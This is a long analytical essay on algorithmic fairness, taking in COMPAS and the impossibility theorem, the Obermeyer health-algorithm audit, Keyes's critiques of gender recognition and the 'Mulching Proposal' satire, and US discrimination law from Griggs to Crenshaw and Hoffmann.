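For group A, with a base rate of 0.5, this simplifies to *x* + *y* = 1. For group B, with a base rate of 0.25, it becomes *x* + 3*y* = 1. Both hold only if *y* is 0 and *x* is 1, so every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. The three requirements are therefore compatible only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Requiring only approximate equality does not help much, because the data must then come close to one of those two cases. Kleinberg and colleagues add that the theorem applies equally to human decision-makers, so replacing COMPAS with a panel of judges who estimated risk would not remove the conflict.

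The base rates explain only part of the gap in false positive rates in Broward County. If precision and true positive rates had been equal, the false positive rate would have been 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. It was actually 1.9 times as high. The gap was wider because COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones, though its slightly higher precision for Black defendants partly offset this. ProPublica also pointed out in its reply that COMPAS flagged more Black defendants than were arrested again, and fewer white defendants than were arrested again.

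Northpointe's answer also covers this. If one group has more high scores, a single cut-off will flag more of its members, including more who would not reoffend. A court could narrow the gap by setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants, but it would then treat two people with the same score differently because of their race. Green notes that US anti-discrimination law would generally bar this kind of departure from sufficiency.

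The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that, of the usual statistical measures, only calibration within groups is necessary for fairness, because a score should mean the same thing for everyone, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Hu objects that unless a score is perfectly accurate, one that is calibrated for one pair of groups will not be calibrated for every other group its subjects belong to. With COMPAS, for example, ProPublica found that 61% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years but only 48% of women, so the label overstated the danger from women. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

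The same entry summarises Babic and Johnson King's view that fairness requires equal care for each group. They look for evidence of unequal care in each group's ratio of wrong flags to missed offenders. In Broward County there were 1.5 wrong flags for each missed offender among Black defendants and 0.8 among white defendants. In the example with groups A and B, the ratio is 1 in both groups, so it gives no evidence of unequal care, even though an innocent member of group A is three times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of group B.

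All these figures are based on arrests, so policing may account for part of the difference in base rates, and the precision that Northpointe relied on is the precision of predictions about who gets caught. Chouldechova wrote that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The theorem supports this view, since it shows that the measures conflict but not which one should be given up. Green thinks the dilemma comes from considering decision points in isolation, and looks for a solution in what happens before and after them.

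### An audit that found something

The best evidence for measuring group differences comes from health care. Many US health systems offer extra care to patients with complex needs but have too few places for all of them. A widely used commercial algorithm ranked patients for these places by the predicted cost of their future care. An audit by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were less likely to get a place than white patients with the same level of need, as *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) recounts.

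The developers had used spending as a proxy for need. Suppose two patients are equally sick, but one has trouble getting to a doctor and goes half as often. The algorithm may correctly predict that this patient will cost $5,000 and the other $10,000, and the hospital will then give the place to the patient with the higher predicted cost. Black patients in the US have had less access to care, so health systems have spent less on them than on equally sick white patients.

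The algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025), so testing it against its own target would not have exposed the racial disparity. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that it would have passed a conventional validity test. To find the disparity, Obermeyer and colleagues had to compare the algorithm's scores with a more direct measure of how sick patients were. They calculated that correcting it would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, a figure that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites.

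*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) estimates that such algorithms affect tens of millions of patients. But the detailed evidence is narrower. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026), Obermeyer and colleagues warned that they had studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre. They later developed a corrected version of the algorithm that predicted risk more fairly and accurately.

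This case is evidence against the suspicion that fairness metrics only distract from real harm. Comparing two groups led to a practical remedy for a disparity that no individual patient could have seen and that nobody need have intended. The case also supports the critics in one respect, because a better ranking does not change the unequal access to care that caused the disparity. It also adds no places to the programme, so each place that goes to a sicker Black patient would otherwise have gone to someone else.

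### Diagnostics and constraints

In their textbook *Fairness and machine learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan take the view that an auditor can use a metric to find a problem without requiring programmers to equalise it across groups. Narayanan later summarised this view, saying that unequal error rates are meaningful, but that any fairness metric is at best a diagnostic that may reveal discrimination in the whole system of decision-making, and nobody should treat it as a constraint. Moritz Hardt had helped write both the 2011 and the 2016 papers that proposed such constraints.

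In the example with groups A and B, equalising error rates can harm group B without helping anyone in group A. Suppose a court wants equalised odds, considers a missed offender twice as bad as a wrong flag, and has only the tool's flags and each person's group to work with. The method in the 2016 paper then leaves group A exactly as it was. In group B it has the court ignore some flags and detain some unflagged people at random, which raises the false positive rate from 13% to 40% and the number of people wrongly flagged from 100 to 300. The two groups then have identical error rates.

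Hardt and colleagues saw the lost accuracy as an advantage because it gives the decision-maker a reason to collect better data on the group it predicts badly. That makes sense for a bank that loses money on its mistakes. In a bail court, much of the harm falls on the 200 extra people in jail. A judge who used the same gap as a diagnostic might ask why the tool is so bad at identifying people in group A who will not reoffend, or whether the court needs to detain everyone the tool flags.

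Hardt and colleagues also proved that two systems can produce identical statistics on metrics of this kind even if one relies on a fair reason and the other on an unfair one, because the metrics depend only on people's groups, the predictions and the outcomes. To tell the systems apart, an auditor needs to find out how the data came about, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they asked why some patients cost less.

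Medical researchers have since made that question a routine check. One item on the 2022 checklist is whether the thing a model predicts is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The 2025 study on bias in health care data tested a tool for choosing a less biased target with a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available records. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (2026) cautions that demographic parity and equalised odds should be used with care in medicine, where patient populations and the consequences of errors vary.

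*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) reports that vendors of software for screening job applicants routinely have it audited for bias and assure employers that it has passed. As far as Narayanan knows, none has let independent auditors test whether the software can predict who will do the job well. Journalists who tried one video interview tool found that it gave the same candidate a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool that rewarded bookshelves could still select men and women at the same rate if both were equally likely to have one behind them.

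Narayanan also credits public pressure over discrimination with some real changes. Amazon scrapped a gender-biased program for screening CVs, and British police altered a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. But he asks whether it would have been just to use COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. A court that detains someone because of a risk score does so to prevent a crime that has not happened, and legal scholars disputed whether the state may do this long before anyone compared error rates.

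Paul Zilly, a defendant whose case appeared in ProPublica's investigation, had stolen a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin. The prosecution and defence agreed on a plea deal that recommended a year in county jail. The judge saw that COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violent crime, rejected the deal and sentenced him to two years in state prison. Zilly could object to that sentence even if COMPAS made mistakes at the same rate for every race.

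## Keyes and the system that passes its audit, 2018 to 2019

Os Keyes, a researcher on human-computer interaction at the University of Washington, has made two arguments that would stand even if error rates were equal, as would the objection to Zilly's sentence. The first is that the categories used by software that guesses people's gender include no correct answer for some people. The second is about a system's purpose, and Keyes made it with two co-authors in a satire about a company that turns old people into food.

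### Software that guesses gender

Automatic gender recognition is a branch of facial recognition that labels people in photographs or videos as male or female. Engineers have proposed it for billboards that advertise cars to men and dresses to women, and for systems that alert an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender enters a toilet. In March 2019 some ticket machines in Berlin used it to give women a discount for International Women's Day, according to VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software*.

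In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) reviewed papers by these engineers to find out how they understand gender. Keyes searched the archives of seven highly cited journals and conferences and found 58 papers, dating from 1995 to 2017, that either developed gender recognition or used it to test a more general technique. Keyes then checked each paper for three assumptions: that there are only two genders, that nobody can change theirs, and that visible features of the body determine it. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Keyes reports.

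| Assumption about gender | 28 papers on gender recognition | 30 papers using it as a test case | All 58 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 26 | 29 | 55 (95%) |
| Unchangeable | 20 | 22 | 42 (72%) |
| Physical | 23 | 12 | 35 (60%) |

The first row is the most reliable, because papers usually state which labels their data contain. The second relies more on indirect evidence. One team found a photograph tagged as female and wrote that they suspected "a man in a wig". Keyes took this as a sign that the team thought gender could not change, since they had not considered that the person might be transgender. Most of the papers that Keyes did not count as making an assumption did not address it.

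Keyes also read 12 papers that used such software to study people, mostly on social networks. None mentioned transgender people or any limit in how the software treats gender. One team checked the software against Twitter profiles. The software labelled 82% of users who called themselves "wife", "mother" or similar as female, and 86% of those who used words like "husband" or "dude" as male. The test left out users who described themselves in neither way, so it could not measure the software's errors on them.

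Suppose 1,000 people walk past a billboard and 20 of them are neither men nor women. A program that labels every man and woman correctly but mislabels the other 20 is 98% accurate. If the engineers leave those 20 out of their test data, its measured accuracy is 100%. An auditor can only compare error rates between groups recorded in the data.

### Why more categories are not enough

Collecting more photographs of transgender people and adding more labels might stop a system from misreading some trans women as men. Keyes acknowledges that engineers had already built systems that included transgender people and had, strictly speaking, succeeded. But Keyes doubts that any list of labels could cover every non-binary gender, and also objects to assigning gender from outside at all. Being transgender means having a gender other than the one society assigned, so on this view a person's own knowledge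 of their gender has to come first. Keyes therefore calls a trans-inclusive system that defines people's gender without their consent "a contradiction in terms".

This last step will not persuade anyone who thinks that the body determines gender. Even someone who accepts it might see little harm in a researcher estimating the share of women among a million accounts without telling the account holders the result. Keyes suggests that such researchers instead use the pronouns and informal labels in people's profiles. This method also infers gender without asking, but it uses what people have written about themselves.

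The objection is much stronger when somebody acts on the guess. If the toilet alarm goes off, a woman may have to prove her gender to a guard or the police, and being stopped is humiliating even if they let her in. Making the alarm equally accurate for everyone would leave the checkpoint in place. Keyes therefore recommends not building such systems. Keyes asks designers whether the toilet needs a gender at all, or whether an advertiser could find out who likes cars instead of guessing gender.

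Keyes did not run any of the software on photographs of transgender people, but called for someone to do so. The review is good evidence of what the engineers assumed, but Keyes had to predict most of the harm.

### A satire in the form of an audit

Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019), in *A Mulching Proposal*, report on an audit of a fictional multinational, Logan-Nolan Industries. The title echoes Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* of 1729, which recommended feeding the babies of the Irish poor to the rich. Logan-Nolan pays the families of old people who volunteer to be rendered into a slurry, which it sells as substitutes for hash browns, bananas and butter. When it runs short of volunteers, it uses an algorithm to search social media and communications data for people with few social ties. A computer vision program picks out those who look over 60, and drones collect them.

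Focus groups dislike the plan, so the company calls in the researchers. They apply the three principles that were then the standard framework for ethical algorithms. A system should be fair (free of biases that lead to discrimination), accountable (answerable to the people subject to it) and transparent about how and why it reaches decisions.

For fairness, the engineers assemble 900 images of employees and their relatives, who have "consented" through their employment contracts. Having "quickly skimmed" Keyes's earlier paper, they add trans men, trans women and non-binary people to their categories, the remedy Keyes had found inadequate. They find that the system selects white cisgender (non-transgender) men at a higher rate than any other group. They are keen to fix this, "unsurprisingly, given the demographics of the average engineering department". They add photographs and data from 3,000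 more people, particularly women, trans people and people of colour, and the rates become much more even.

For accountability, the drone now gives each person ten seconds to object. Anyone who objects speaks to a customer service operator, or "death doula", who can reverse the decision. After a death, the company sends the family the serial numbers of the products that contain their relative, and the family has 30 days to appeal. Since the company cannot bring the relative back, it offers the family another old person of equal or greater "wholesomeness and social utility" at a discount.

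For transparency, the drone lists the variables behind the decision, such as the number of Facebook friends and birthday cards, with the person's score on each. People who narrowly escape get the same list by post, which the executives welcome as free advertising. The company puts up signs warning of the drones and treats them as a way of obtaining consent. It also waives its right to sue outside researchers who examine the software, and opens a website where the public can upload their own photographs and data to see how the model would score them.

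Nearly every reform brings the company more data or publicity. The appeals might save a few people, but only by the company's own criteria. A man can tell the operator that he is 58 or has plenty of friends, but he cannot argue that the company has no right to kill lonely old men.

Real systems also limit what people can say in their own defence. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes software that determined whether sick people could have a state-funded carer. One question was about foot problems, and an assessor recorded that one person had none because they were an amputee.

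### What the two tables show

Keyes and colleagues say they will test whether false positives and false negatives fall evenly across races and genders. Their two tables instead give the share of each group that the system selects before and after the audit, a mismatch that may be part of the joke. Readers cannot calculate error rates from these shares, because the tables do not record who really is old and friendless.

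The tables cover 30 combinations of six racial groups and five genders. Each figure below is a simple average of the combinations in a group.

| Group | Selected before the audit | Selected after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| White | 16.9% | 43.9% |
| Asian-American | 8.9% | 52.2% |
| African-American | 9.1% | 50.7% |
| Latino | 8.4% | 50.2% |
| Native American | 6.0% | 52.0% |
| Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | 4.7% | 48.6% |
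| Cisgender men | 22.8% | 51.1% |
| Cisgender women | 16.6% | 49.5% |
| Trans men | 2.3% | 49.5% |
| Trans women | 1.6% | 49.3% |
| Non-binary people | 1.7% | 48.7% |
| All 30 combinations | 9.0% | 49.6% |

The rate for white cisgender men stays at 44.6%, and the other 29 rates rise. If the 900 people were spread evenly over the 30 combinations, the original system would select 81 and the improved one 447. The biggest increases are among transgender and non-binary people, who were safer when the company had little data on them. White people go from the most likely of the six racial groups to die to the least likely.

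The numbers are invented, and every increase for cisgender men is a multiple of ten percentage points, as if someone had changed only the first digit. The satire is still mathematically sound, because a metric that compares groups does not limit how many people a system selects in total. The company could also have equalised the rates at zero. The improved system selects 49.6% of people, about as many as a coin toss would, and killing people on a coin toss would satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds.

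The improved system still fails the four-fifths rule if every combination of race and gender counts as a group and not being selected is the good outcome. Before the audit, 55.4% of white cisgender men were not selected, compared with 99.3% of Hawaiian and Pacific Islander non-binary people, a ratio of 0.56. Afterwards, the lowest rate was 43.1%, for Latino cisgender men, and the highest was 58.8%, for white non-binary people, a ratio of 0.73. An auditor who looked only at the racial averages would find that the ratio had fallen slightly, from 0.87 to 0.85, and would pass both versions.

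Nobody in the story compares the selection rates of people over and under 60, although the system is designed to select the old. A group metric could have revealed the difference, but a company trying to equalise the rates might kill young people as well.

### The authors' own criticisms

Near the end, Keyes and colleagues imagine a troubled reader, who first complains that they have treated the algorithm's failures as implementation faults to be fixed with better data, and have ignored "whether murdering the elderly might be morally obscene in principle".

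The argument from illegitimate purpose is that a system can pass an audit for fairness, accountability and transparency and still do something that nobody should do, so passing is not enough to justify it. One counterexample proves this, even an absurd one. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of legitimacy. An algorithm has mathematical legitimacy if it is accurate at the problem its makers set, and social legitimacy if there is a good reason to distribute an opportunity by solving that problem. Logan-Nolan's system could identify friendless people over 60 without error and still have no social legitimacy.

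The satire criticized a view that people in machine learning did hold, though a defender of fairness research could reply that nobody ever thought fairness was enough. The textbook chapter agrees with the satirists that legitimacy "should precede other fairness questions". But *Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022), a survey of critiques, cites Ben Green and Lily Hu's description of the dominant view in machine learning, that a system is necessarily fair if it meets the chosen fairness criteria. Green and Hu object that this leaves out whether the tool's basic purpose is just.

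Fairness metrics can still be useful even though a harmful system can pass them, just as brake tests are useful even though a getaway car can pass them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) states that fairness is necessary but not sufficient for a just system. The satire raises a doubt about whether it is necessary. If Logan-Nolan stopped killing women but kept killing men, the rates would become less equal and many people would live. A change can therefore be an improvement without making the rates equal.

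Mulching is also too easy a case to settle the hard ones. Readers can condemn a company that turns people into food without a theory of legitimacy, but they need one to judge whether a court may hold a defendant for a crime that has not happened, or whether an employer may rank applicants by a score it cannot explain. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often invoke legitimacy without drawing on political philosophy, and so cannot say how anyone should justify the power to make those decisions.

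The imagined reader next objects that the researchers, by working with the company, have given its work scientific approval, and calls them collaborators "in the sense of Vichy France". The reader's last criticism is that they have treated ethics as a checklist and ignored the context and existing inequalities. The story offers an example of this that the authors do not develop. Someone whose friends have died or whose children have emigrated will get fewer birthday cards, so the system picks people who have already lost the most. The auditors check only race and gender, and do not ask why some people are alone.

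### From a wrong purpose to structural harm

During the company's user testing, a man named Colin gives the feedback "Ow!" while the machine is mulching him. His complaint does not depend on how the company treats anyone else. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, use the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between comparative injustice, which depends on what others get, and non-comparative injustice, which depends only on what the person is due. Their example is a judge who denies parole to every defendant, whatever the facts. The judge treats all groups equally but still denies some defendants the parole they deserved. Nearly all fairness metrics are comparative, so they do not detect non-comparative injustice.

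Colin's death is therefore a wrong to one man, with an obvious culprit. It is not a systemic harm, because anyone watching can see it when the decision is made, and the company could prevent it then. The satirists need a further premise to reach a conclusion about structures, and their second and third criticisms each suggest one.

The second criticism is that audits can help unjust institutions survive. The textbook chapter warns that debating how such an institution distributes its benefits and burdens is "at best a waste of time" and at worst helps to prop it up. It also notes that campaigners often attack a system for treating groups unequally because that argument is easier to make, which can backfire when the firm equalises its decisions. Anyone who had opposed Logan-Nolan because it killed too many white men would have lost that objection after the audit. The AI Now Institute, a research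 organisation, likewise warns that audits may entrench the technology industry's power and draw attention away from structural responses. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane, Ruane and colleagues, 2022) argues that "debiasing" datasets can also give the illusion that the problem has been solved.

A story cannot settle whether a certificate of fairness makes people more willing to accept a harmful system. Researchers could test this by showing people such a system with and without a certificate and asking whether they would accept it. Audits can also have the opposite effect. After ProPublica's figures made COMPAS notorious, many more people asked whether courts should use such scores at all.

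The third criticism is that the harm a system does may depend on the institutions around it, which the metrics leave out. *POTs* (2018) imagines a program that distributes police officers fairly between neighbourhoods, and points out that meeting the metric would not make the policing as a whole fair, because the officers might still treat people differently once they arrived.

Bennett and Keyes (2019), in *What Is the Point of Fairness?*, give the example of programs that look for signs of autism in children's faces and repetitive movements, which researchers have built hoping to shorten the wait for a diagnosis. They train the programs on children who have already been diagnosed, and doctors are less likely to recognise autism in girls and in some ethnic minorities. A program may therefore miss the same children that doctors miss. More varied training data might help, and Bennett and Keyes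 grant that fairness would be better than doing nothing.

They think it would leave a deeper problem. A formal diagnosis can determine who gets support, and a program that provides one adds scientific authority to the power psychiatrists already have over patients. The label can also expose a child to harmful therapies meant to change autistic behaviour. These harms could occur even if the program diagnosed every child correctly, because they depend on what other people and institutions do with the diagnosis. Such harm is much closer to structural harm than anything in the satire.

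It is also harder to condemn, because some families want an early diagnosis for the help it brings, and psychiatrists would still control access to that help if researchers abandoned the program. Bennett and Keyes question whether earlier diagnosis is better for children, and studies of children diagnosed at different ages could help answer that. The premise about surrounding institutions therefore has to be checked for each system, with evidence about what those institutions do.

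### Keyes as an auditor

Keyes later audited a dataset of more than a million images of 38 transgender people with Jeanie Austin of the San Francisco Public Library (Keyes and Austin, 2022, *Feeling fixes*). A laboratory at the University of North Carolina, Wilmington, had taken the images from YouTube videos in which people recorded how hormone treatment changed them. The laboratory wanted facial recognition systems to identify people despite such changes.

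The laboratory's head had told journalists that the videos carried licences allowing reuse, that the team shared only links to them, and that it had stopped sharing them in 2014. Keyes and Austin obtained about 90 emails under the state's public records law and followed the links. Every video they could identify had YouTube's standard licence, which prohibited such reuse. The laboratory had approved all 16 requests for the data, from 15 institutions in seven countries, and was still giving researchers access in 2017. The video files themselves were online without a password in April 2021. Keyes and Austin found no record that the laboratory had contacted the people in the videos. They wrote to seven of these people, and none replied.

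No comparison of error rates would have uncovered this. But the two auditors could investigate largely because the university was a public body with a duty to release records, and many of the researchers who had received the data ignored their questions. They conclude that audits have a point but are "toothless", because the other organisations involved have no obligation to take part. They want to create such obligations, and to change developers' organisations so much that nobody there would think of building a harmful system, which they call "un-inventing" it.

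In 2026 Keyes and Hutson returned to the satire with three new co-authors. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026) criticises pluralistic alignment, which means training language models to reflect the differing values of different communities. Its fictional company surveys 32 communities, throws out complaints and replaces them with computer-generated answers. The company then measures success by how closely its kill rate for each group matches the rate the community prefers. Its results are excellent by this measure. In one community the error for dissidents is 0.00, meaning that the company killed them at the rate the community preferred. In a footnote, the authors drop the satire to say that they do not think all alignment work is evil, but that they object to treating values as a technical problem if that allows systems to do harm.

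## Discrimination law and Hoffmann's critique of fairness, 1971 to 2026

Computer scientists took much of their fairness vocabulary from US discrimination law, including "protected groups" and "the four-fifths rule". Anna Lauren Hoffmann, an information scholar at the University of Washington, argues that they also adopted the law's weaknesses. Legal scholars had described those weaknesses decades earlier, after studying how courts treated Black workers and schoolchildren. Since 2025 the federal government has been abandoning disparate impact, the part of the law that depends least on finding someone to blame.

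### A power station in North Carolina

Disparate treatment occurs when an employer treats someone worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, so the worker has to prove a motive. Disparate impact claims, which date back to the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), concern the effects of a neutral rule and require no proof of motive.

Duke Power employed 95 people, 14 of them Black, at a generating station in Draper, North Carolina. Until 1965 it employed Black workers there only in the Labor Department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in the other four departments. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination in employment, took effect on 2 July 1965. The company dropped its racial restriction that year, but began to require a high school diploma for transfer out of Labor. On 2 July it also began to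 require new employees in every department except Labor to pass two aptitude tests. From September, existing workers without a diploma could transfer if they passed two tests.

The Court had no pass rates from the plant. It relied on census figures and on an earlier case involving another employer whose tests included the two used at the plant.

| Requirement | White | Black | Black rate ÷ white rate |
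|---|---|---|---|
| Finished high school (men in North Carolina, 1960) | 34% | 12% | 0.35 |
| Passed the tests (earlier case) | 58% | 6% | 0.10 |

Both ratios are far below the 0.8 that the EEOC later adopted as its threshold.

The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, and the company paid two thirds of the tuition for employees finishing high school. The Supreme Court accepted this finding but still ruled for the workers, because Congress had aimed Title VII at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". Duke Power had never studied whether diplomas or test scores were related to job performance. White employees hired before the diploma rule were doing their jobs well and earning promotions without a diploma. The Court allowed tests but said they must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

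Courts turned this into a three-step procedure. The worker shows that a rule disadvantages a protected group, the employer may answer that the business needs the rule, and the worker can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A program that scores job applicants is a kind of aptitude test, and an employer that buys one without checking whether it predicts performance is in much the same position as Duke Power.

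### Freeman and the blameworthy perpetrator

In *Legitimizing Racial Discrimination Through Antidiscrimination Law*, the legal scholar Alan David Freeman (1978) wanted to explain why so much racial inequality had survived 25 years of Supreme Court rulings against discrimination. He distinguished the victim's perspective from the perpetrator's. To its victims, discrimination is a set of conditions, such as having no job, little money and poor housing, and the problem lasts as long as the conditions do. From the perpetrator's perspective, it is a series of wrongful acts, and a court has finished its work once it has stopped them.

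Freeman thought courts had adopted the perpetrator's perspective through the ideas of fault and causation. Fault separates a few blameworthy people from everyone else, who may regard themselves as innocent and resent having to contribute to a remedy. Causation requires victims to trace a particular condition to a particular wrongdoer. In Detroit, for example, a district court found that officials had deliberately segregated the city's schools, and concluded that the schools would be all Black within a few years unless the remedy included the suburbs. In 1974 the Supreme Court refused to include the suburbs without proof that discrimination by the state or a school district had caused the segregation between districts. White families could therefore avoid integration by moving a few miles to the suburbs.

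Freeman thought *Griggs* was the closest the Court had come to the victims' perspective, but the Court soon limited the decision. *Washington v. Davis* (1976) concerned a verbal test for police recruits in Washington, DC, which Black applicants failed four times as often as white ones. The Court held that this disparity did not violate the Constitution unless someone had designed the test to produce it. Title VII still allowed impact claims against employers, but a constitutional challenge to a tax, a welfare rule or a licensing scheme now needed evidence of discriminatory intent.

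Freeman also saw a limit in Griggs. Black applicants in North Carolina had gone to inferior, segregated schools, but because the Court asked only whether a test predicted job performance, their schooling had no bearing on whether the test was lawful. An employer with a valid test could lawfully turn away nearly every Black applicant, and an employer using an accurate hiring algorithm would have the same defence.

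### Crenshaw and the workers who fitted neither claim

Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, examined cases in which Black women sued their employers. In one, five Black women sued General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs when it laid off workers by seniority. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women before 1964, although those women were white. It dismissed the race claim and suggested that the plaintiffs join another race case against the company. It would not let them combine the two claims because it feared that doing so would create a "super-remedy".

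A numerical example shows the difficulty. Suppose an employer considers 100 people from each of four groups for promotion: white men, white women, Black men and Black women. It promotes 50 from each of the first three groups and 35 Black women.

| Comparison | Lower rate | Higher rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white candidates | 42.5% | 50% | 0.85 |
| Women and men | 42.5% | 50% | 0.85 |
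| Black women and any other group | 35% | 50% | 0.70 |

The employer passes the four-fifths rule on race and on sex, and fails it only when someone looks at Black women separately.

Looking at Black women separately creates another problem, as happened when a woman named Moore sued Hughes Helicopters. Between 1976 and 1979, Black women held at most 2.2% of the company's first-level supervisory posts and no jobs in its top five labour grades. Because Moore had complained of discrimination against her as a Black woman, the court doubted that she could represent white women and refused to let her sue on behalf of all women. She then had to prove disparate impact with figures for Black women alone, and the court counted only those it considered qualified. It added that promoting two more Black women would have brought the number of Black women supervisors up to the expected level, and that this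 shortfall was too small to prove disparate impact.

If the employer in the example treated everyone alike, a gap of at least 15 percentage points between two groups of 100 would arise by chance about 3% of the time. With 20 people in each group, it would arise about a third of the time, and a court would probably dismiss it as luck.

Crenshaw cites one court that avoided these mistakes and protected Black women under Title VII. She argues more broadly that courts treated white women's experience as the standard form of sex discrimination and Black men's as the standard form of race discrimination. White men's claims of "reverse discrimination" also combine race with sex, but she found no court that had rejected one for that reason.

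### From bad actors to bad data

Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, finds that work on fair algorithms repeats three limits of discrimination law. The first, which she takes from Freeman, is that lawyers looked for a bad actor. People in technology similarly look for designers with "blindspots" or, if nobody meant any harm, for "bad data" or "bad algorithms". Her example is the common phrase that biases "sneak in" to a system, which implies that they come from outside when institutions keep producing them. She is equally sceptical of firms that send their staff to a few all-day seminars on unconscious bias and then consider the problem solved.

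Suppose a firm's hiring program gives women low scores because it was trained on data from ten years in which the firm hired mostly men. An engineer can rebalance the data, and women's scores may improve. But if the firm hired few women because the job required late meetings that parents of young children could not attend, the women it now hires may soon leave.

### Why more subgroups are not enough

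The second limit, which Hoffmann takes from Crenshaw, is the tendency to examine one characteristic at a time and consider only disadvantage. Michael Kearns and colleagues had already addressed part of this problem in 2017, with methods for checking whether an algorithm is fair to groups defined by a huge number of combinations of characteristics. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations. Such an audit would find the disparity in the promotion example, given enough data.

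Hoffmann calls this an improvement, but not intersectionality in Crenshaw's sense. Crenshaw showed how the courts' own rules left Black women without protection; she was not asking courts to count more categories. An auditor who searches through combinations of categories takes the categories as given and reports which combinations do badly. At General Motors, the auditor would have found that Black women lost their jobs. To find out why, the auditor would have had to connect the seniority rule with the company's refusal to hire Black women before 1964.

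Hoffmann thinks Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study of facial analysis software comes closer, because it shows that a system's own labels can produce distinctions between groups. But making the software work on a wider range of faces does not settle whether the police or other institutions should use it. As an example of what "inclusion" can involve, Hoffmann's later article *Terms of inclusion* (2020) describes how low-paid workers secretly photographed homeless people and students to make a facial recognition dataset more diverse.

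She uses appeals to show how equal error rates can cause unequal harm. Hardt and colleagues' rule equalises the chance of a wrong decision, but a richer person is more likely to have the time and money to contest one. Suppose a fraud detection program checks 1,000 innocent people in each of two groups, one richer and one poorer, and nine out of ten appeals succeed.

| | Richer group | Poorer group |
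|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Appeal | 60 | 20 |
| Win the appeal | 54 | 18 |
| Still wrongly flagged | 46 | 82 |

The false positive rates are both 10% when the program makes its decision, but 4.6% and 8.2% after the appeals. An auditor could measure the rates after appeals just as easily, so the example shows a problem with when auditors usually measure error rates, not with measuring them at all. Hoffmann's point also includes how much worse the same mistake is for someone with no savings, which would be harder to measure.

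### Harms that are not about jobs or loans

The third limit is a focus on rights, opportunities and resources. Hoffmann borrows an example from disability studies. A building without wheelchair access excludes people who are capable of working there, because its designers assumed that everyone walks. Dividing money or job offers more evenly will not let them in. She thinks that data and algorithms also contain assumptions about what is normal, and that these assumptions shape how people understand fairness.

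Hoffmann's example from computing is Safiya Noble's account of the explicit and degrading results that Google returned for the search "black girls". No one lost a job or a loan because of those results. Hoffmann argues that a firm can pay back money, but that apologies, small changes to the system and even compensation mean little after an attack on someone's dignity.

Wang and colleagues' experiments on image search partly support her, since errors that fitted a stereotype upset women more than neutral errors did. But attention to dignity carries its own risk in court. Tristin Green warns in *Beyond Personal Offense in Antidiscrimination Law* (2026) that focusing on particular victims and their psychological harms is as dangerous as focusing on individual bad actors. If courts asked each woman who saw the search results to prove how much they hurt her, the courts would again overlook the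 organisation that published them.

### The traps of abstraction

Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and three colleagues made a related argument to engineers in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). Engineers use abstraction to manage complexity. They treat a program as a box with inputs and outputs so that they can improve it without considering everything around it. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness belongs to the whole social and technical system, and describe five traps that catch people who look for it inside the box:

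- The framing trap is to leave out part of the system that determines whether the outcome is fair.
- The portability trap is to move a tool to a new setting where it may mislead or do harm.
- The formalism trap is to reduce fairness to a formula, although people dispute its meaning and settle it partly through procedures.
- The ripple effect trap is to overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the organisation that adopts it.
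- The solutionism trap is to assume that the best solution involves technology.

Pretrial risk scores illustrate the framing trap. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 60 of 100 white defendants and 60 of 100 Black defendants. Judges follow that recommendation for 57 of the white defendants but only 48 of the Black defendants, and detain everyone else. An engineer who tests only the tool will find equal rates, even though the court releases fewer Black defendants. The judges in Albright's study did override recommendations more often when the defendant was Black. To avoid the trap, an auditor would have to include the judges' decisions.

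Selbst and colleagues' list is easier to use than Hoffmann's critique because a team can go through it before building anything. However, the list does not tell them how far to widen the frame. After including the judges, they could also include the police, the schools and the housing market, but they would eventually have to stop and make a decision.

### How far the law escapes the critique

Part of Hoffmann's first objection doesn't apply to disparate impact law, since the workers in Griggs won without proving that anyone meant to harm them. Hoffmann cites Freeman on fault and causation but leaves out his discussion of Griggs. Computer scientists borrowed mainly from disparate impact law. The criticism about focusing on bad actors applies much better to disparate treatment claims and to constitutional cases since 1976.

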